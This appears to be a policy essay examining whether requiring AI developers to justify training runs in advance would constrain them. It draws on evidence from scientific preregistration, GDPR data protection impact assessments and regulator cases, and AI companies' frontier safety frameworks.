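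A large penalty for omitting data from a company's list of training data would probably work better than protection for disclosing it, provided that inspectors could compare the list with what the company has stored. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual revenue is about the right size. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it comes to $1.5 billion, the amount Anthropic agreed to pay to settle the lawsuit over pirated books.

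## Does preregistration constrain scientists?

Scientists have long made the kind of promise a developer would make by justifying a training run in advance. When they preregister a study, they file their hypotheses and analysis plan in a dated record before seeing the results. Other researchers have compared hundreds of these plans with the resulting papers, and their findings give some idea of when a plan constrains the person who wrote it.

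### Choosing the test afterwards

Suppose a researcher gives volunteers a pill that does nothing and measures ten outcomes, such as blood pressure, weight and sleep. By convention, she calls a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If the ten outcomes are independent, the probability that none looks significant is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. So there is about a 40% chance that at least one outcome will make the pill appear to have an effect.

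If she then writes a paper about that outcome alone, readers will think the risk of a false positive was 5%, when it was eight times as high. She may do this in good faith, having come to believe that sleep was the interesting outcome all along. Scientists call this kind of searching *p-hacking*, after the p-value, the probability that she compares with 5%. If she names sleep as her main outcome before the trial, the risk for that outcome is 5%. She can still report the other nine, but readers know to be more suspicious of them.

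A developer has the same freedom if it decides which safety test counts after seeing the scores. Suppose the imagined model with 500 billion weights is dangerously good at hacking, and the company runs ten tests that each have a 20% chance of missing this. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one reassuring result would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Tests of the same model tend to err together, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 20%.

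The company can also choose how to run a single test. Better tools raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a set of software problems from 33% to 62%. If the limit had been 50%, whether the model passed would have depended on the choice of tools.

### Fewer successes

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers record the main outcome a trial will measure. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none had been registered in advance, and 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onward had been registered, and only two (8%) reported a significant benefit.

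The later researchers could have reported successes if they had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results. Twelve of the 25 registered trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that without registration, the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000.

They also warn that they cannot show registration caused the drop. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become directly involved in running most of its trials. The kind of outcome had also changed, but this accounts for little of the difference. Ten of the 17 early benefits were on intermediate measures such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which are easier to shift than death rates. Yet among the trials on their list that counted events such as deaths,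 heart attacks and strokes, seven of the 14 early ones found a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

Psychologists have a stricter version of preregistration called the registered report. A journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data, and if it accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the result. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

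Part of that gap comes from publication bias rather than from researchers sticking to a plan. Journals prefer positive results, and researchers often don't submit negative ones, so positive results are overrepresented in ordinary psychology papers. A registered report removes this bias as well as the researcher's freedom to choose an analysis later. van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, add that the 96% may be high because it counts hypotheses that the results only partly supported.

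The effect disappeared when van den Akker and colleagues left out registered reports. They took 193 psychology studies that had won a prize or a badge for preregistration and matched each with a similar study from the same year that wasn't preregistered. The share of positive results was 69% with preregistration and 68% without. However, the researchers who preregistered more often calculated how many participants they needed (55% against 23%), and their median sample was 216 people instead of 116. Writing a plan may have made them think about sample size, or careful researchers may have been more likely to write plans.

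Two studies from May 2026 show a similar contrast between loose and strict schemes. In *The Uptake of Preregistration*, Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) examined 2,006 sports science papers from 2024. The results fully supported the hypothesis in 61 of 134 preregistered papers (45%) and 608 of 1,072 others (57%). They consider this difference too small to matter in practice.

Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, found a much larger difference in parapsychology, the study of claimed psychic abilities. A registry at the University of Edinburgh has accepted plans in this field since 2012. Its administrators question every plan for a study meant to test a hypothesis and have asked for changes to almost all of them. Researchers cannot edit or withdraw a plan once testing starts. Results supported 16 of 100 hypotheses in the registered studies, compared with 95 of 204 in unregistered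 studies from the same journals.

Parapsychology is a useful case because most scientists think psychic abilities don't exist. If they are right, nearly all of these successes are false, and a scheme that reduces them is working. Even 16% is more than the 5% expected by chance, perhaps because some experiments had other faults, such as letting participants pick up clues through their ordinary senses. The findings warrant caution because Watt helped to found the registry and researchers had posted no results for 15 of the 53 eligible studies.

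| Comparison | Kind of plan | Positive results with a plan | Positive results without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and Irvin | Main outcome on a public registry, for large trials with public funding | 8% | 57% |
| Scheel and colleagues | Journal reviews the plan and guarantees publication | 44% | 96% |
| Wiseman and Watt | Registry reviews the plan and makes it permanent | 16% | 47% |
| Bennett and colleagues | Any preregistration | 45% | 57% |
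| van den Akker and colleagues | Preregistration that earned a badge or prize | 69% | 68% |

The researchers counted positive results in different ways, so the rows are only roughly comparable. None of them randomly assigned which studies had a plan.

### Plans that researchers did not follow

Researchers often depart from their plans, which makes a weak effect less surprising. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) checked every clinical trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015 against its protocol or registry entry. It counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the trial's paper disclosed the change, but 58 of the 67 trials still had discrepancies.

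That total includes minor lapses. Researchers correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes they had specified, but only 55% of the secondary ones. Thirteen trials left out at least one main outcome altogether. Researchers also added an average of more than five outcomes per paper without identifying them as new, which can let them report an encouraging result when the main one is disappointing. Earlier studies that examined the direction of such switches found that they favored significant results in about half of the trials.

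All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that forbids undeclared changes. Goldacre and colleagues sent them a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect a trial's main results. The plans were public, but the editors best placed to enforce them didn't think that was their job, or disagreed about the rule.

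Psychologists have done no better. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, collected 38 plans behind papers that carried a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science*. Nobody at the journal had reviewed these plans. The researchers excluded 11 because they couldn't identify the final plan or because the plan lacked basic details. Of the other 27 studies, two followed the plan completely and one disclosed all its departures. The remaining 24 each had at least one departure that the paper did not fully disclose.

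Some of the departures were trivial. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra child by mistake, and said so. Other departures could change a result. A researcher who can decide afterwards whose data to drop, for example, has much of the freedom that preregistration should remove. In 12 studies the paper did not fully disclose changes to the rules for excluding participants, and in 13 it did not fully disclose changes to the statistical analysis.

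Hypotheses also change between registration and publication. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (2023) compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles and found that 52% of the studies had dropped at least one hypothesis and 57% had added at least one. In sports science, Bennett and colleagues found that of 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis, 93 had registered a different one or none at all.

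Not all of this should be read as cheating. If researchers were adding hypotheses to improve their results, the added hypotheses should be more likely to be significant, but the 2023 comparison did not find enough evidence that they were. Many researchers probably wrote a hurried plan and did not look at it again. The distinction may not matter much to a regulator, since a developer that forgets its stopping rule is no safer than one that deliberately ignores it.

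### Detail, review and checking

Economics offers the best chance to separate the effect of registering a study from the effect of writing a detailed analysis plan, because the field's main registry requires only basic information and makes the plan optional. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomized trials in 15 leading journals. Researchers had preregistered 83 of the trials, 44 of them with an analysis plan.

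Brodeur and colleagues examined results just on either side of the 5% line. If researchers keep adjusting an analysis until it crosses the line, too many results will lie just past it. Registration alone made no detectable difference to this pattern. Among registered trials, though, the share of these borderline results that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower when there was a plan. Publication bias was smaller too. They estimated that journals were 1.38 times as likely to publish a significant result as an insignificant one when the trial had a plan, and 2.09 times when it was registered without one.

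These findings are less certain than they appear because only 44 articles had plans, the comparison was not in the researchers' own preregistration, and the difference disappeared at the looser 10% significance level. Trials with plans also did no better at the 5% threshold than unregistered trials. This counts against the idea that detailed plans prevent p-hacking, although the researchers who wrote plans may have differed from those who didn't register.

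Vague entries help to explain why registration alone did so little. Some economists listed their outcome as something like "health outcomes", where a precise entry would have been "incidence of cardiac arrest". About a third of the results in registered articles concerned outcomes that did not appear in the registration. The match was slightly *better* for vague registrations than for specific ones (74% against 68%), because a vague entry fits almost anything the researcher later reports. A developer that promised to "evaluate cyber risks" would have the same advantage. It would give up much more freedom by writing a sentence like this:

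*We will test the model on these 100 software flaws, with three attempts at each, 2 million tokens per attempt and our best available tools, and we will stop training if it exploits 30.*

A good template can draw out some of this detail. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) assessed 300 studies and found that researchers who used more comprehensive templates typically wrote plans that someone else could follow. But undisclosed departures from the plan were also frequent in these studies, so a better template isn't enough.

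Review before the work starts probably matters more. A reviewer can reject "health outcomes" before the researcher has results to protect. Wiseman and Watt argue from the Edinburgh figures that registries reduce bad practice only when they involve real scrutiny and transparency. The table above is consistent with this. However, two strict schemes and a few loose ones are a small sample, and the strict schemes differ from the others in several ways.

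Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours to check each trial against its plan. A regulator would need longer to check an advance justification against the developer's test results, but the cost would still be tiny compared with that of a training run of $50 million or more. The journals' rejection letters suggest that whoever makes the comparison also needs a way to publish the findings or make somebody act on them.

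Most of the economists with detailed plans had chosen to write them, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might disappear if journals made plans compulsory. Lawmakers also face this problem, because a reluctant author can satisfy a rule with a plan that excludes nothing. The heart trials are an encouraging exception, since registration was compulsory for the later ones. But a public funder supervised those trials closely, and most AI developers have no such funder.

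### A study and a product

Researchers run studies to learn whether something is true, while developers train models to use or sell them. The evidence from science therefore applies mainly to the part of an advance justification that covers tests and thresholds. Ethics committees and funders judge whether a study should happen at all, separately from preregistration. A developer would have to explain why a training run should happen in its statements of purpose and risk.

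Registered reports seem to work partly because the journal guarantees publication, so a psychologist loses little if her hypothesis fails. A company whose model fails a safety test may lose a launch, and no regulator could promise it the same revenue either way. It would therefore be a mistake to expect the 44% and 96% figures to carry over to AI. The Edinburgh registry is a closer comparison because it reviews plans but can't guarantee publication.

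A developer that finds a dangerous ability is also supposed to retrain the model or add safeguards and then test again, whereas a researcher should not keep adjusting a pill during a drug trial until the results improve. Retesting brings back the problem of the ten outcomes in another form. If a test has a 20% chance of missing a danger and the developer's repairs don't work, the model has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. A plan could deal with this by requiring new test problems after each repair and making the developer report every attempt.

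An outsider would have trouble checking that last requirement. Goldacre and colleagues could compare two public documents, but only the developer knows how many tests it ran. Without access to the developer's logs, a regulator might receive one reassuring score and never learn of the other nine.

The two cases differ most over departures from the plan. Scientists accept that plans have to change. Claesen and colleagues repeat the saying that plans "are not prisons", and list good reasons to depart from them, including errors in the plan, unexpected circumstances and suggestions from reviewers. Willroth and Atherton (2024) offer a template for reporting such changes. Bennett and colleagues planned to have a second person check 10% of their articles, found more disagreement than they were comfortable with, checked all 2,006 instead, and explained the change in the paper. It improved the study,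 so a rule against it would have been foolish.

Disclosure is usually enough in science because the main harm from a hidden departure from the plan is that readers trust the result too much, and once they know about it they can trust the result less. A safety threshold is meant to limit danger. If a company announces that it has raised a limit because its model exceeded the old one, the announcement doesn't make the model any less dangerous. AI companies have revised their own thresholds after seeing results. So a developer could reasonably replace a broken test or tighten a limit on its own, as long as it disclosed the change, but it should need someone else's agreement to loosen a limit. The original filing could set out which changes need agreement.

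### Attempts in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have a partial substitute for preregistration. Benchmark organizers often fix the scoring method and keep the answers to some questions secret, so that entrants can't pick a more flattering measure afterwards or tune a model to the answers. This works within one benchmark, but it doesn't stop a company from entering ten and advertising the best score.

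A few machine learning researchers have tried full preregistration. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 at which reviewers judged proposals before the researchers had run the experiments. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) suggested questions that researchers who study language software could answer in advance. The practice has remained unusual, understandably, because a typical machine learning project consists of many cheap experiments, each of which changes what the researcher wants to try next. A plan from the first week would soon be out of date.

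A large pre-training run is expensive, and a company does one rarely, after months of smaller experiments. In these respects it resembles one of the big heart trials more than an ordinary machine learning experiment, so a plan written just before it would have a better chance of staying relevant.

Dated forecasts are another precedent. Pimpale and colleagues committed to a number and a date when they forecast AI agents' hacking scores, so anyone could see that the forecast had probably been too low. A developer that filed its own forecasts before each run could be checked the same way.

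## Does the GDPR's duty to document in advance change what organisations do?

Scientists mostly preregister studies by choice, or because a journal or funder asks them to. The GDPR has made a similar task compulsory in the EU since May 2018. Companies and public bodies must record why they use personal data and, if the use is likely to put people at high risk, assess that risk before they start. Regulators can fine those that don't. Because the law covers most training on web text, some AI developers have already had to write a document much like an advance justification.

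A GDPR assessment is narrower than a justification for a training run. It deals with harm to people from the use of their data, so a developer could write an excellent one without considering whether its model will be able to break into computer networks.

### From a stated purpose to a regulator's advice

Under the GDPR's accountability principle, a company must follow the law and be able to prove that it does. If it can't explain to a regulator why it kept a million email addresses, it is in breach even if nobody was harmed.

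| Article | What the organization must do | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(b) | Collect personal data for a specified purpose, and not use it later in an incompatible way | The people concerned, through a privacy notice |
| 5(2) and 24 | Be able to demonstrate compliance, and keep its safeguards up to date | A regulator that asks |
| 30 | Keep records of its purposes, the kinds of data and who receives them | A regulator that asks |
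| 35 | Complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before high-risk processing | Normally nobody outside |
| 36 | Consult the regulator before starting if a high risk would remain | The regulator |

Article 35 requires a company to document four things. For the imagined model with 500 billion weights, the company would describe the planned training and its purpose, and explain why it needs web pages that contain people's names. It would also describe the possible harms to those people, such as the model repeating a home address or inventing a criminal record, and its planned safeguards, such as deleting phone numbers from the files and filtering the model's answers.

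A company doesn't normally have to publish its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) or send it to anyone, so the DPIA is the mildest kind of advance justification.

The exception is prior consultation under Article 36, which applies when a DPIA shows a high risk that the organization cannot sufficiently reduce. The regulator has eight weeks to give written advice, can take six more in a complex case, and can forbid the processing. But the organization judges whether the remaining risk is high. A fourteen-week consultation would last more than twice as long as the imagined model's 47-day pre-training run, so a company in a hurry has good reason to add another safeguard to the document and conclude that the risk is acceptable. No EU-wide count of prior consultations seems to exist, and none of the AI cases described below appears to have begun with a consultation.

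### What practitioners report

The best survey of the evidence is *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024). It reviews research on how organizations use privacy impact assessments, the older and broader practice from which the DPIA developed, and includes 45 of the 746 studies found in its search.

Some of these studies describe real changes. When staff write the assessment early, they can still drop an intrusive feature easily. They also have to justify each use of data to colleagues, and sometimes find that nobody can justify a particular use. A Dutch field study found that assessments improved when project owners and managers had to sign them.

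Other studies describe staff completing the form because they must, then putting it "on a shelf". Some organizations wrote the assessment after they had settled the design, when changes were expensive. Others analyzed the risk to themselves and neglected the risk to their customers. Consultants depended on income from the companies they assessed, and one practitioner described clients who wanted the final report worded so that critics could not use it. Even when an assessment recommended good safeguards, nobody necessarily checked that the organization had adopted them.

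Both accounts are believable, and the same company could produce a useful assessment for one project and an empty one for the next. The review can't show which kind is more common, because only four of its 45 studies used surveys and most of the rest were case studies, interviews or personal accounts. Several of the favorable studies came from companies such as Nokia, Siemens and Vodafone describing their own procedures.

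No study in the review compares outcomes, such as leaks or complaints, between projects that had an assessment and similar projects that didn't. So we don't know whether assessments change outcomes, or by how much. Researchers have learned a lot about preregistration by comparing scientists' plans with their papers. They can rarely do the same for DPIAs, because organisations seldom publish them.

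In one well-documented case, a DPIA commissioned by a customer rather than the developer changed a product. In 2018 the Dutch Ministry of Justice commissioned and published an assessment of Microsoft Office, which found that the software sent Microsoft data about how people used it without giving them adequate information or control. During 2019 Microsoft added privacy controls and accepted stricter contract terms. The Dutch government was a very large customer and could threaten to take its business elsewhere. The software was also already in use, so the case is better evidence that public scrutiny by a powerful buyer works than that assessment in advance does.

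### Fines and orders

Data protection officers, who oversee compliance inside organizations, don't think the law has made compliance normal. In a 2024 survey by noyb, an Austrian group that brings privacy complaints, 74% of them expected regulators to find significant violations at an average company (noyb's *DPO survey*). The respondents may not be typical. For a later survey, *Evidence Based GDPR Optimisation* (2026), noyb recruited people through its own newsletter and social media, which probably attracted those who share its concerns.

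Among survey respondents, 67.4% said a regulator's fine against their own company would persuade decision makers to comply better, and 61.5% said fines on other organizations would help. But only 1.3% of cases before EU regulators end in a fine, according to noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine*.

Regulators sometimes punish a missing or inadequate assessment. In 2020 Finland's regulator fined a water company €16,000 for tracking its employees' vehicles without completing a DPIA. In 2019 Sweden's regulator fined a school authority 200,000 kronor, about €20,000, for using facial recognition to take attendance. The authority had not properly assessed the risks or consulted the regulator first.

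Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) later imposed a larger penalty, fining the Department of Social Protection €550,000 over its collection of face scans for a public services card. The DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains that the department had written a DPIA, but it lacked details that the law requires about necessity and risk. The DPC also ordered the department to stop processing the scans within nine months unless it could identify a valid legal basis. The department has appealed. Because the DPC also found that the scanning itself was unlawful, the penalty doesn't show how large a fine an inadequate DPIA would bring on its own.

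Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) matters most for AI because it is the lead EU regulator for the many large technology companies with European headquarters in Ireland. It has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each fine before the DPC can collect it, and companies usually appeal the large ones. Orders to change a product can take effect sooner. IAPP's *Key takeaways from Ireland's DPC annual report* describes how the DPC enforced new default privacy settings for children on TikTok and Instagram while appeals were still pending.

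A regulator also depends on the company's documents being true. During a long inquiry, TikTok told the DPC that it didn't store European users' data in China. In April 2025 TikTok disclosed that some data had been stored there, which it had discovered in February. The DPC expressed "deep concern" and opened a second inquiry, but it had learned of the error from TikTok.

### Grok and Meta AI

While developing its AI model Grok, the social media company X gave Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) a data protection impact assessment. On 7 May 2024, X began training on Europeans' public posts before all the agreed safeguards were in place. The DPC discovered this in July and asked X to stop. X refused, according to IAPP. The Journal reported that the DPC told the High Court X had also refused to delay the next version of Grok.

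The Data Protection Commission (DPC) applied for an emergency order, a power it had never used before. The DPC later reported that the judge, Ms Justice Reynolds, remarked that X "seems to have accepted" that the safeguards were necessary, yet had not introduced them until months after the processing began. On 8 August X agreed to suspend its use of the posts, as the DPC announced in *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). X later deleted the dataset.

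X's own assessment hadn't stopped it from starting early. But the DPC had seen that assessment, so it knew which safeguards were missing and didn't have to begin by persuading a judge that X needed them. This is probably the clearest case of a document written in advance helping a regulator intervene in AI training. It also shows that such an intervention can come late. If X had been pre-training the imagined model, the 47-day run would have ended on 23 June, before the DPC knew there was a problem, and deleting the posts would not have undone the training.

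In April 2025 the DPC opened a broader inquiry into whether X's use of public posts for Grok was lawful, and it was still gathering information at the end of that year. X then caused a similar problem with Grok Bot, an AI agent, and again stopped only after training had begun. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) relayed a POLITICO report that X had trained models on information the bot had gathered about other people, and had suspended the practice when the DPC asked.

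Meta planned to start training its AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts in late June 2024, and noyb filed 11 complaints about the plan, as noyb's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) recounts. Meta paused the plan at the DPC's request, and the two negotiated for the rest of the year. Meta started training at the end of May 2025, days after a German court refused to block it. By then it had given users clearer notices and an easier way to object, added filters and revised its DPIA.

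Meta's users therefore got better protection than under the original plan, but Meta was delayed by 11 months and still trained on much the same kind of data for much the same purpose. People who think Meta should have asked for consent will see a document revised to defend a decision it had already made, while those who mainly wanted a workable way to object will see a real improvement. In either case, the DPC's request to pause probably did more to change what Meta did than the original DPIA.

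Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) presents this kind of early intervention as its normal method. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme in which companies discuss products with DPC staff before processing starts. According to Woollacott's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (2026), the DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services in this way between 2021 and 2025, and 72% of its decisions raised problems with transparency. The DPC told companies that a later explanation could not make up for failing to inform people beforehand. The figures show that the DPC often found something to correct, but not how often companies changed their plans, and the DPC was assessing its own work.

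A stronger example is a case in which companies gave up a valuable source of data, rather than just changing their wording. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents would read in users' email and messaging accounts. On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that it had "secured clear commitments" that this would not happen. But the DPC didn't name the companies or explain how it had learned of their plans, so they may have changed course because of its questions rather than any DPIA.

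### PaLM 2 and ChatGPT

The Data Protection Commission's one case about the data protection impact assessment itself is an inquiry it opened on 12 September 2024 into whether Google had to complete an assessment before using Europeans' personal data to develop PaLM 2, a large language model, and whether it had done so (Data Protection Commission, 2024). Google announced PaLM 2 in May 2023 and began replacing it with Gemini that December, nine months before the inquiry opened.

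The inquiry was still undecided at the end of 2025. It should be quick to establish whether Google has an assessment dated before the training. Deciding whether the law required one is harder. A ruling on that point would come much too late to change PaLM 2, but it would matter to every developer that trains on the European web.

Italy's regulator, the Garante, moved faster against OpenAI, ordering it to stop processing Italians' data on 30 March 2023, ten days after a bug exposed some ChatGPT users' information. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later with a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a form that let people object to training on their data.

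The Garante's final decision had much less effect. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because it found that the company had trained on personal data without a valid legal basis. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026 (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026). The court based its ruling on jurisdiction alone (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). OpenAI had set up its European headquarters in Ireland in early 2024, while the Garante was still considering the case, and the GDPR gives the lead in cross-border cases to the regulator in the country where a company has its main base.

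The court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to an analysis by the legal scholars Christakis and Monga in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Three years after the Garante's first order, the case had still not produced a judgment on what developers must establish before training.

### When the training was unlawful

The DPC had meanwhile asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, for a common position. The board replied in December 2024 with *Opinion 28/2024*.

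Much of the opinion concerns "legitimate interests", a legal basis for using personal data without consent. A company relying on it must identify a lawful and specific interest, show that it needs the data and cannot reach its goal in a less intrusive way, and weigh that interest against the rights of the people concerned. AI developers use this basis because they can't seek consent from everyone who has posted on the web. A company that has not recorded its reasoning will struggle to prove that it weighed those rights before training.

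If a developer had no valid basis for using the data, a regulator can fine it, restrict its use of the data or order it to erase the part of the dataset it used unlawfully. If the developer can't erase only that part, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset, or even the model, where that would be proportionate. Erasing the imagined model would mean losing the whole training run. Regulators should consider how serious the breach is, the risk to people and whether retraining would solve the problem.

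What happens to later uses of the model depends on who uses it and whether it still contains personal data:

- If the developer uses a model that retains personal data, regulators decide case by case how far the original breach affects that use.
- If another company uses such a model, regulators will ask whether it checked where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a breach.
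- If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, so the original breach doesn't make that use unlawful. Regulators can still penalize the training.

The rule for other companies could give developers a commercial reason to keep good records. A bank that wants to build a service on the imagined model now has grounds to ask the developer what went into it, and can buy from someone else if the answer is poor.

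The rule on anonymous models may instead encourage developers to train first and fix the legal problem afterwards, since they can keep using a model if they succeed in making it anonymous. They would need solid evidence, because the EDPB requires the chance of extracting anyone's personal data to be insignificant and won't accept a developer's assertion alone.

The opinion covers only training without a legal basis, so it doesn't address a developer that had a valid basis but skipped its DPIA. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided, in a case about a German asylum file, that failing to keep Article 30 records did not by itself make the processing unlawful. If the courts treat a missing DPIA the same way, the developer would face a fine but would probably keep its model. The maximum fine for breaching Article 35 is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, which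 is half the maximum for having no legal basis. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1 billion, a serious deterrent if companies expected to pay it.

### Proposals to simplify the duty

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would replace national lists of the kinds of processing that need a DPIA with a single EU list, and introduce a common template and method for writing DPIAs. It would also confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train AI, subject to safeguards and a right to object. A proposal from May 2025 would exempt most organizations with fewer than 750 employees from keeping Article 30 records unless their processing was likely to be high-risk.

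None of this would excuse a large developer from writing a DPIA when its training was likely to put people at high risk. With a single list, a company would know before it started whether it needed a DPIA, which could spare regulators part of the argument they are having over PaLM 2. A common template would make DPIAs easier to compare, and might lead companies to include details they now omit, as fuller templates did for preregistration. But it wouldn't have made X finish its safeguards before it began training Grok.

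## Have frontier safety frameworks constrained the companies that wrote them?

AI companies have also made advance promises of their own in frontier safety frameworks, which explain what dangerous abilities a company will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026. Unlike most DPIAs, the frameworks are public, so outsiders can compare them with what the companies later did.

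When a commitment in a safety framework becomes burdensome, the company can keep it anyway, rewrite it before it takes effect, or break it. A law against breaking these commitments would not stop a company from rewriting them first.

### How a framework works

To write a framework, a company first describes a capability threshold in words, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. It then chooses a test result, such as 30 software flaws out of 100, that would suggest a model may have reached the threshold. Next it lists the safeguards that such a model would need, perhaps software that blocks hacking requests and stricter limits on who can copy the weights. If a model reaches the chosen result, senior managers have to decide whether those safeguards are in place and whether to continue.

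Anthropic's first policy tied these steps to training with unusually exact numbers. The company would test its models every three months, or sooner if their *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. The tests were supposed to include a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed would stay below the threshold even if its effective compute grew sixfold. Since the next test was due after a fourfold increase, Anthropic would still have a 1.5-fold margin (6/4) when it learned of a problem.

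A buffer like this could stop a run before the model became dangerous, but it depends on forecasting dangerous abilities, which developers can't yet do reliably. Anthropic's public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a list of shortfalls from October 2024. The company admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, because its techniques couldn't give confident predictions. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the tasks named in the policy, and left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step.

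These departures were small, and Anthropic disclosed them itself, unlike most of the medical researchers whom Goldacre and colleagues checked. But it then loosened two of the rules it had failed to meet, extending the interval between tests from three months to six and removing the sixfold buffer. Anthropic argued that the short interval had forced staff to run tests often instead of improving them. That may well be true, since it used the three extra days to get better results from the models.

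### What companies promised about training

At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training, "as appropriate", to decide which risks were intolerable, and to publish a framework by February 2025. Four more joined later. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the model's risks below its own thresholds.

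Developing a model includes training it, so the companies promised to stop a training run if necessary. But each company sets its own thresholds and, under the words "as appropriate", can decide whether to assess anything before training. The frameworks of four leading developers are more specific about release than about training.

| Company and version | Starting or halting training | Release and internal use | If rivals take less care |
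|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Delay development in two situations that depend on what rivals are doing | Keep at least the current protections against chemical and biological misuse; report on risks every three to six months | No duty to delay if a careless rival is close |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Halt development at the "critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards | Safeguards before release at the "high" level | May adjust its own requirements, on stated conditions |
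| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Draw up a response plan when a test gives early warning; no automatic halt | Safety case before release and, for abilities that speed up AI research, before large-scale internal use | Presents its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry |
| Meta, February 2025 | Stop development at the "critical" level if it cannot reduce the risk | No release at the "high" level | The "critical" level covers only harm that the model would "uniquely enable" |

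None of the four frameworks requires a written justification before a training run starts. Any company that has promised to halt would do so after a test of an existing model.

All four frameworks also make allowances for competition. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Meta's wording has a similar effect with fewer conditions, because Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable an attack if a competitor has already released a model that can plan it.

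OpenAI's rule on halting came close to applying in August 2026, when the company paused some reinforcement learning after signs that Astra might reach the critical level for hacking. OpenAI described its approach as going beyond the framework, so although the threshold may have prompted the pause, managers chose how long it lasted and what would end it. This is still probably the closest a written threshold has come to interrupting a leading developer's training.

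### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy has the longest history, and the company has had to decide several times whether to follow it. The policy originally grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon would need ASL-3 safeguards, which included software to block dangerous requests and answers, and better protection against theft of the model's weights.

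In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, its strongest model at the time, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, though it had not established that it had. Looking back on the first two and a half years of its safety framework, Anthropic (2026) credits the framework with pushing staff to build increasingly accurate filters, because they knew a launch depended on them.

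Anthropic kept this promise even though doing so was a burden. But Anthropic is judging its own policy, and a company might have built such filters anyway to avoid becoming known for helping a terrorist. OpenAI's behavior under a similar framework gives Anthropic's account some support. Two months later, OpenAI also treated ChatGPT agent as high-risk for biology without proof that it had reached that threshold, and added safeguards before launch.

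However, Anthropic called the burden reasonable for the operation of the company, and the safeguards were ready when the model was. The case shows that a framework can make a company finish its safeguards before a launch, but Anthropic never had to decide whether to stop training and wait for them.

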